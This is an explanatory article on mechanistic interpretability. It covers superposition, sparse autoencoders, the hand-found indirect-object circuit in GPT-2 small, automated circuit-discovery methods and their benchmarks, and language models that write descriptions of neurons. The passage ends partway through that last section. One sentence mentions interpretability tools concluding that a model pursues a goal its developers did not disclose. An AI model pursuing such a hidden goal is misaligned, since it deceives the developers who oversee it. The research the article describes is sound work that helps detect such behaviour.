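# Automated interpretability tools that reproduce human analysis of neural networks

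## How do people work out what a neural network is doing?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts those numbers until the network does well on many examples. Developers write the procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns, and a finished network may write good prose or working code without anyone knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that examines a network's internal computations. Researchers produced its best-known early results by hand. Since the early 2020s they have also been building software to do the same work, much of it based on language models. Understanding that software requires knowing what the researchers were doing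 by hand.

### The parts of a language model

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

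The residual stream is a running total. Because each layer only adds to it, a researcher can work out how much each layer contributed to the final total.

Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, add to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then brings over a transformed mixture of their information, mostly from the tokens with the largest weights. Researchers say that the head "attends" to those tokens. MLP layers work on one token at a time. Each neuron in an MLP layer takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a number. A component's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

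After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The difference between two tokens' logits determines their relative probability. A difference of 4 makes one token e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the other.

GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 heads in all. By convention "head 9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

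### Why one neuron may respond to several things

A natural first step is to examine neurons one at a time and see which inputs activate each one. This sometimes works well in image networks, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves and little else. It works less well in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and people's names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and no short description fits it.

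Researchers look for features, which are patterns or directions in the activations that represent something in the input or output. A feature may correspond to a single neuron or to a particular combination of hundreds. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions.

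In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this by training a tiny network to store five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping directions cause interference, since an active feature also registers faintly as its neighbours. But if features are rare, neighbours are seldom active together, so the interference does little harm. Larger spaces have room for many more features. Only n directions can be at right angles to one another in n dimensions, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

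If language models do the same, each neuron is an axis that overlaps with many feature directions, and we would expect to see polysemantic neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis for large language models in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), because polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

The standard response to superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation vector h and produces a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder multiplies z by a matrix D, whose columns are the candidate feature directions, and tries to get h back. In the original version, training minimises

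‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term punishes errors in the reconstruction, the second punishes the use of many or large entries, and λ sets the balance. A good result expresses each activation as a sum of a few features out of thousands or millions, and many of those features are far easier to describe than neurons are.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have drawbacks. Barez and colleagues report that between 10% and 50% of the features in a badly tuned SAE may never become active. The reconstruction also loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model built with a tenth of the computing power. An SAE also does not label the directions it finds, so someone still has to work out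 what each one stands for.

### Locating, describing, testing

Sharkey and colleagues compare interpreting a neural network to reverse-engineering an engine, which involves taking it apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and checking that hypothesis. Explaining how a network performs a particular task has three stages. The researcher first locates the components that matter for the task (localisation), then describes in words what each one does, and finally tests the description by intervening in the network and checking whether the effects match the predictions. If the test fails, the researcher returns to an earlier stage. This usually happens several times, though published papers tend to show only the final account. The components that remain in that account, together with the connections between them, form a circuit.

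Researchers mostly use four techniques, and the first two only observe the network without changing it. An attention pattern is the table of weights that a head assigns, token by token. It is easy to obtain and quickly suggests ideas, but it shows only where a head gets its information, not what the head does with it. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a list of the tokens that the network would rank highest if it stopped there, and comparing the lists from successive layers shows how an answer develops. However, the middle layers may not hold information in the format that the unembedding is meant to decode, and a token's presence on the list does not prove that later layers use it.

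The other two techniques interfere with the computation, so they can support causal claims. Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crude way is to set the component's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output. Many researchers prefer to replace the output with its average over a set of inputs, which removes only what varies between inputs.

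Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation with the one that the same component produced on a different input. In an invented example, a model given the prompt "The capital of France is" assigns Paris a logit of 14 and Rome a logit of 10, a difference of +4. On "The capital of Italy is", the scores swap and the difference is −4. A researcher reruns the France prompt but inserts head A's activation from the Italy run, leaving the rest of the model to compute as normal. The difference drops from +4 to −2, which is 6 of the 8 points separating the two prompts, so head A carries much of the information about which country the question concerns. The same operation on head B only moves the difference from +4 to +3.8, so the researcher can probably ignore head B.

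Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. If both prompts ask for a city and head C signals that the answer should be one, its activation will be the same on both, and swapping it will change nothing, however important the head is to the answer. Finding head C would take a second prompt that does not ask for a city, so much of the skill in this kind of work lies in choosing which prompts to compare.

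### A circuit found by hand

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, is the most thoroughly studied analysis done by hand. It examines how GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

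A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and saying the one that is left. The researchers concluded that the model does something similar with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
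| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
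| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | final "to" | mostly the names | Take over if the name movers are off |

When the model processes the second "John", two kinds of attention head detect the repetition. Duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads rely on a previous-token head, which has already recorded at "went" that the preceding word was "John". An induction head at the second "John" attends to "went" because of that record. Both kinds of head write their result to the residual stream at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) attend from the final "to" back to the second "John" and copy the result to the residual stream at "to", where it affects which tokens the name movers attend to. The name movers then attend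 to "Mary" rather than to either "John", and copy her name to the output.

The analysis ran in the opposite order, from the output back. Its main tool was a refinement called path patching, which changes a head's effect along one chosen route while holding the other heads at their original values. This separates the head's direct influence from its influence through other heads. The replacement activations came from matching sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name is repeated and no answer stands out.

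Only a few heads acted strongly and directly on the output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. After locating these first parts, the researchers worked out what the first three heads do. These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. The researchers then calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The description "copies the name it attends to" is therefore well supported by both the attention patterns and this calculation.

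One step further back, four heads had a large effect on where the name movers attend. When the authors patched all four, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". But the signal from these heads might mean "avoid the word John" or "avoid that position", and the original sentences cannot separate the two. So the authors built versions of the sentences in which the name, the position or both were altered, and patched in activations from each. A simple sum fitted the results with an average error of 7%:

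logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here position is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and name is 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. With both reversed, the model scored "John" 3.16 higher than the other name. Position has more than twice the effect of the name, so the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on a pointer to a place in the sentence.

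The researchers tested their descriptions of the earliest heads outside the task. On strings of random tokens repeated once, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any others in the model, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token. The researchers acknowledged skipping some checks for lack of time, including a study of these heads' parameters.

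Surprisingly, switching off all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads that had been doing little on this task took over the copying. The paper suggests that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, may have caused the model to develop these backups, but does not establish this. Such compensation is a problem for anyone who relies on ablation, because a component can do important work and still look dispensable when removed.

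### How good was the explanation?

Wang and colleagues tested the finished circuit in three ways. The first test was faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. They replaced the heads outside the circuit with their averages over the three-name sentences and left the MLP layers running. The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's, retaining 87% of the original performance. But a smaller circuit with half as many heads, lacking the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1. A circuit can evidently score well on faithfulness while leaving out components that the model uses.

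The second test, completeness, was designed to catch such omissions. If the circuit contains everything relevant, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should harm both equally. It did when the researchers removed heads at random or a group at a time, while the cut-down circuit did much worse on these checks. But a deliberate search turned up sets of heads for which the circuit and the full model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit was still missing something. The third test, minimality, checked whether every head was needed, and each made a difference of at least 1% in some setting.

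They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the gift made the model favour "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead had no such effect (0.4%). This is good evidence for the general idea, although they conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

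The largest gap in the analysis is the MLP layers, which it barely examined. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model preferring "John". The circuit is best read as an account of how attention heads route information in one type of sentence, and it was a strong account by the standards of its time. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model" (Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*). It is still a popular test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task and model because the answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways and there is a published analysis to compare with.

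### Why automate it?

Five people produced this partial account of one sentence pattern in a model that was small even then. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) notes that circuit analysis has typically taken several researchers and a lot of time, and nobody proposes to analyze a whole modern model that way.

The case for automation differs by stage. Localisation is repetitive: patch a component, record the effect, move on to the next. Automated circuit search runs that loop as a program. Description has to cover a very large number of features. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 130 working years to describe the 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, whereas a language model can read the passages that activate a feature and propose a description in seconds. Testing is harder to automate. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers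 rely on intuition and design custom experiments for each hypothesis, so recent tools let a language model choose and run its own experiments. Testing may also benefit most from automation, because Sharkey and colleagues point out that the time and effort involved have long led people to test their explanations too little.

Saying that a tool "reproduces human analysis" can mean at least three things. The tool may find the same parts, for instance by searching GPT-2 small and returning the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified. It may give the same description of a part, such as that head 9.9 copies names. Or it may reach the same conclusion about a whole model, such as that the model is pursuing a goal its developers did not disclose. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. For example, Haklay and colleagues give their system the list of components in advance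 and ask it only what they do, so even a perfect result would not show that it could have found them.

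## Can a program find the circuits that researchers found by hand?

In 2023 researchers began writing programs to automate the patching that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. Most of these programs search over the connections between components rather than the components themselves, because an attention head may contribute to a task through only a few of the later components that use its output.

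Because the residual stream is a sum, a program can change what head A contributes to head B without changing what A contributes to anything else. Each such connection is an edge, and a circuit is a subset of the edges. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, counting each attention head's three inputs separately (what to look for, what to match it against and what to copy). That makes about 2^32,000 possible subsets, far too many to try, so every method needs a shortcut.

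### Removing one edge at a time

The best-known early program is ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The researcher supplies prompts that produce the behaviour, a matching set of "corrupted" prompts that do not, and a threshold τ. The program then works as follows:

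1. It starts with every edge in place and sorts the components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component it goes through the incoming edges one by one. It replaces what the edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt and runs the model again.
3. It measures the damage. If the damage grows by less than τ, the edge stays out for the rest of the search. Otherwise the program restores it.
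4. It moves one component further back and repeats this until it reaches the input.

The measure of damage is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned model:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

Here P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the full and the pruned model give to token t, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. Suppose τ is 0.05 and earlier removals have already brought the divergence to 0.10. Removing one more edge raises it to 0.12, an increase of 0.02, which is less than τ, so the program removes the edge. Removing the next edge would raise it to 0.20, an increase of 0.08, so the program keeps that one. Each decision depends on the ones before it, and Conmy and colleagues got different results in one experiment when they changed the order in which the program visited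 the edges.

The main example was the greater-than circuit, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) worked out by hand in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small assigns higher probability to two-digit endings above 32. They traced this to earlier components, including attention heads, that pick up the start year, and to the last few MLP layers, which raise the probability of later years. In the corrupted prompts, the start year ends in 01, so almost every two-digit ending gives a later year.

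ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belonged to the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. But the circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues encoded it, so ACDC missed 74% of them. The encoding involved some guesswork, since the original analysis did not list every edge.

That result also came from one run at one threshold. Conmy and colleagues then varied the threshold, τ, and measured the share of reference edges that ACDC kept and the share of other edges that it wrongly kept at each value. They plotted the first share against the second. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing.

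| Task | Edges in reference circuit | AUC using KL divergence | AUC using the task's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 262 | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| IOI | 1,041 | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Docstring | 37 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Proportion of x's | 10 | – | 0.679 |
| List reversal | 15 | – | 0.200 |

The last two rows are for tiny transformers compiled from programs, so their circuits are known. The right-hand column shows the results when ACDC measured damage with the original researchers' metric, such as the logit difference for IOI. For greater-than and IOI, the AUC fell to about the level of guessing. The 68-edge result came from one of those runs, so it seems to reflect a well-chosen threshold more than typical performance.

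On IOI, an eight-minute run of ACDC found nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, and these nine were enough to do the task. It did not find the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit. Those appeared only at a much lower threshold, along with several heads outside the published circuit. On the docstring task, in which a four-layer model predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, ACDC improved on the human analysis. It included head 1.0, which the human analysts had left out of their main circuit and later added to improve the circuit's performance. It also left out two heads that they had listed but that turned out to be irrelevant to these prompts.

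ACDC also misses redundant attention heads. If either of two heads is enough to trigger a later step, removing one does no damage, so the program discards it. Removing the other would then do damage, so the program keeps it. The resulting circuit includes only one of the two heads, and the search order determines which. GPT-2's backup name movers cause a similar problem.

### Estimating every edge at once

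Testing 32,000 edges exactly takes about 32,000 runs of the model for each pair of prompts, and larger models have more edges and slower runs. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the runs with an estimate. Let L(e) be the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference, as a function of the vector e that an edge carries. Activation patching measures L(e_corrupted) − L(e_clean) directly. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

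L(e_corrupted) = L(e_clean) + (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∇L(e_clean) + higher-order terms

where ∇L is the gradient, the rate at which L changes as each entry of e changes. Dropping the higher-order terms leaves

effect of patching ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∇L(e_clean)

Running the network once on each of the two prompts gives the activations of every edge. One backward pass, the computation used to adjust a network during training, gives every gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score every edge in the network.

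An invented example shows when the gradient-based estimate of patching works and when it fails. Suppose an edge carries a single number a and the logit difference is L(a) = 4a − a², whose gradient is 4 − 2a. If a is 0.5 on the clean prompt and 0.4 on the corrupted one, the true effect of patching is 1.44 − 1.75 = −0.31, and the estimate is close at (0.4 − 0.5) × 3 = −0.30. If a is instead 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the true effect is 0 − 4 = −4, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at a = 2 is zero. The estimate uses only the gradient at the clean value, so it doesn't account for how the gradient changes between the two values.

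In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge and keeps those with the largest scores. It recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, with a small fraction of the compute. But the scores were poor estimates of patching. On the docstring model, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and tended to overstate them by a factor of about two. Rough estimates can still rank the right edges near the top, but it is odd that an approximation to patching matched the human circuits better than ACDC, which uses real patching. This suggests that agreement with human circuits is a crude test of these methods.

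Attribution patching can also underestimate a head's effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that it does so by a factor of 4.4 for head 4.11, one of the previous-token heads in the IOI circuit. For the greater-than task, adding the second-order term of the expansion raised the overlap with the five heads that exact patching ranks highest from 70.1% to 83.2%.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) had already tackled the flat-gradient problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input:

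score of edge (u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of component u on the clean and corrupted prompts, x and x′ are the vectors that represent the two prompts' tokens, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient with respect to the input of component v. In the invented example, five steps from 0 to 2 give gradients of 3.2, 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 0. Their average is 1.6, so the score is −2 × 1.6 = −3.2, which is much closer to the true −4 than 0 was. The example blends the activation, whereas EAP-IG blends the prompts' token vectors and runs the model on each blend. EAP-IG must compute gradients m times instead of once, and Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough.

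### Does the circuit do the job?

Hanna and colleagues judged EAP-IG mainly by the faithfulness of its circuits, with everything outside them corrupted, rather than by agreement with hand-found circuits. The usual formula puts faithfulness on a common scale:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the measure of performance, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with every edge corrupted. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully corrupted model −0.5 and the circuit 2.7, faithfulness is 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8.

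Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits and often much more so. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of around 0.6, while circuits chosen by exact patching passed 0.8. On subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"), EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges, because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP layer too low.

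That edge explains much of the disagreement between overlap and faithfulness. Overlap counts all edges equally, but the model depends on some more than others. A circuit can contain nearly everything in the human version and still fail because it lacks one connection that the rest depends on. Conversely, a program that found the half-size IOI circuit described earlier would score badly on overlap, even though that circuit was more faithful than the full one. Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits for different tasks. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

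Faithfulness also has a weakness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the score depends on how researchers run the test. To run a circuit alone, they have to replace everything else with zeros, averages, or activations from another prompt. They also have to choose whether to replace whole components or single edges, and whether to do so at every token or only at some. The paper reviews seven well-known studies, no two of which made the same choices.

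They then retested the IOI circuit, whose published score was 87%. Replacing edges instead of whole heads pushed the median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Using activations from other prompts instead of average activations lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero. Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

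Whether an edge belongs to a circuit can depend on how researchers ablate it. In the compiled network that computes the proportion of x's, one edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Swapping in the value from another prompt changes nothing, which implies that the edge is not in the circuit, but setting the value to zero destroys the information, which implies that it is. Conmy and colleagues had used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer while searching with values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, ACDC and two rival methods recovered the circuits of both compiled networks perfectly. Two studies that ablate differently may therefore disagree about the circuit for the same behaviour and prompts without either being wrong.

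### Which method is best now?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) fixed these choices for everyone in *MIB*, a benchmark with a public leaderboard. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, on four models from GPT-2 small up to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each method ranks the edges or components, and the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. Two scores summarise the resulting curve, with k as the share of the network in the circuit:

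CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) goes up whenever the circuit does the task more strongly, even beyond the level of the full model. CMD (circuit–model distance) goes up whenever the circuit departs from the full model in either direction, so lower is better. CMD is the natural choice for anyone who wants to explain what the model does. Some of the 2025 CMD results were:

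| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. Searching over edges clearly beat searching over whole components. Exact patching, which all the estimates approximate, did badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is so slow. They also point out that it tests each edge alone, and the effect of removing many edges together may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

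Later work improved on these baselines. In a competition built on the benchmark, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) beat EAP-IG by combining the scores of several methods, and also by using EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for a second search. The second-order correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies* beat EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of the six settings tested.

As of September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), led the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns a ranking of the network's parts by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-ranked parts, replaces the rest with their values from the corrupted prompt, and adjusts the ranking to improve the output.

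The lead is large, but the leaderboard score, CPR, is a doubtful measure. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would get a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and add that CPR mostly reflects large circuits, so even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from circuits that contain at least half the network. On their own measure, which gives small circuits more weight, MAttr was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component.

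In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with their own method, JuntaLearner, and found that most of MAttr's advantage on CPR came from overshooting. On CMD, where lower is better, JuntaLearner averaged about 0.24 over twelve combinations of model and task, while MAttr averaged about 0.92. MAttr's circuits did recover the behaviour at smaller sizes, so its ranking is useful for finding parts that can produce the right answer, which is a different aim from reproducing the model.

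JuntaLearner patches sets of components together, and it can also hold later components at their original values so that they cannot compensate. The IOI circuit shows why preventing compensation might matter. With ordinary patching, the backup name movers appear more important than the name movers (an effect of 0.74 against 0.14), because the backups take over when the name movers fail. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues prevented this, the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60.

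In wider tests, though, JuntaLearner scored only slightly higher than plain patching of one head at a time. With one fixed setting per model, it averaged 0.65 on a measure of how much damage removing a circuit does, compared with 0.64 for plain patching. Preventing compensation lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama. JuntaLearner had a clearer advantage in speed on a large model, taking at most 16 minutes on Llama-3.1, where exact patching took 97.

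MAttr is the leading method for finding a small set of parts that can do the task. There is no clear leader for finding a circuit that behaves like the model, since the second-order correction and JuntaLearner have each beaten strong rivals on CMD, but neither has beaten the other. For either goal, programs can now do in minutes a search that once took researchers much longer, and they can do it on models far larger than GPT-2 small.

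### A list of parts

All these methods output a ranked list or a diagram. It may include head 9.9 and an edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9, but it does not show that head 9.9 copies names or that head 8.6 steers it away from the repeated name. Conmy and colleagues set out to automate only the patching and left interpreting the parts to the researcher. Three years later, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) describe much the same division of labour in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, with people still doing most of the explaining while programs increasingly locate the parts.

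A correct diagram can hide behavior that needs explaining. In the docstring model, head 1.4 does two different jobs at two places in the text. The human analysts noticed this because they examined each position separately. ACDC was run on whole heads to save time, so it returned head 1.4 as a single node.

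## Can a language model describe a neuron as well as a person can?

A circuit search ends with a list of components that still need descriptions. Programs that write such descriptions first appeared in image recognition, where a researcher can often tell what a neuron responds to by looking at pictures. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, used images whose pixels people had labelled with concepts such as "tree" or "wheel". For each neuron, the program marks the image regions that activate it strongly and measures how much they overlap with the regions labelled with each concept. It then labels the neuron with the concept that has the largest overlap, so it can only use concepts that people have labelled in the images.

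MILAN, a 2022 system, writes a phrase of its own instead. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that it looks for the phrase with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the regions that activate the neuron:

PMI(d, E) = log [p(d | E) / p(d)]

Here p(d | E) is the probability of phrase d given the regions E, and p(d) is its probability for images in general. Dividing by p(d) penalises phrases that would suit almost any image. In an invented example, "objects" has a p(d | E) of 0.10 and a p(d) of 0.08, a ratio of 1.25. "Bicycle wheels" has values of 0.02 and 0.001, a ratio of 20, so MILAN would choose it.

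### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They applied it to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Explain.** The researchers run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activations. For each neuron, GPT-4 sees the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the numbers attached to the tokens, and writes a short description.
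2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

With aₜ as the real activation on token t, sₜ as the simulated one, and ā and s̄ as their averages, the score is

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²]

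A perfect simulation scores 1, and one with no relation to the real activations scores about 0. The table shows an invented neuron's activations on five tokens, with simulations that three different descriptions might produce.

| | The | report | is | due | Friday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 | |
| "Deadlines" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 0.99 |
| "The word 'due'" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.81 |
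| "Documents" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |

For "the word 'due'", the real activations average 3 and the simulated ones 2. The products of the deviations add up to 50 and the squared deviations to 48 and 80, so r = 50 / √(48 × 80) ≈ 0.81. The score is high even though the description misses "Friday", because the strongest token contributes most of the sum of products. Halving every prediction would also leave the score unchanged, because correlation does not depend on scale.

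Bills and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which they replaced a neuron's real activations in GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions changed, compared with the change from using the neuron's average activation. This test took too much computation to run widely, so they mostly used the correlation, which agreed with it reasonably well. They also checked that people preferred higher-scoring descriptions.

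Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly. The average score was 0.15, and scores fell in deeper layers, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting" in its summary of the work. Descriptions written by human contractors scored higher than GPT-4's, but still low.

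If people also do badly, the neurons themselves may be hard to describe, since many are polysemantic. An experiment by Bills and colleagues supports this. They started from random directions in the activations of layer 10, had GPT-4 describe each one, and then adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better. Atkinson and Feucht report that after several rounds the directions' average score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gain is expected because the procedure optimises the score, but the result does show that the network contains directions that GPT-4 can describe.

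### Cheaper scores for millions of features

Sparse autoencoders also find such directions, but they find so many that simulation was impractical. In July 2024 the non-profit research group EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own software. That software became Delphi, a widely used open-source library. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

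The explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, sees 40 short passages that activate a feature, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. A scorer model then has to use that description to sort passages into active and inactive. Paulo and colleagues chose a yes-or-no test because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so knowing when it is active matters more than knowing how strongly. There are two main versions of the test:

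- **Detection** shows the scorer whole passages and asks which ones activate the feature. Given the description "American football positions", it should accept a sentence about a tight end and reject one about the months in *The Lord of the Rings*.
- **Fuzzing** marks some tokens in each passage and asks whether the marks are in the right place. The scorer should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" marked.

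The usual summary of the answers is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct items accepted + share of incorrect items rejected)

A scorer that accepts 80 of 100 active passages and rejects 70 of 100 inactive ones gets ½ × (0.80 + 0.70) = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

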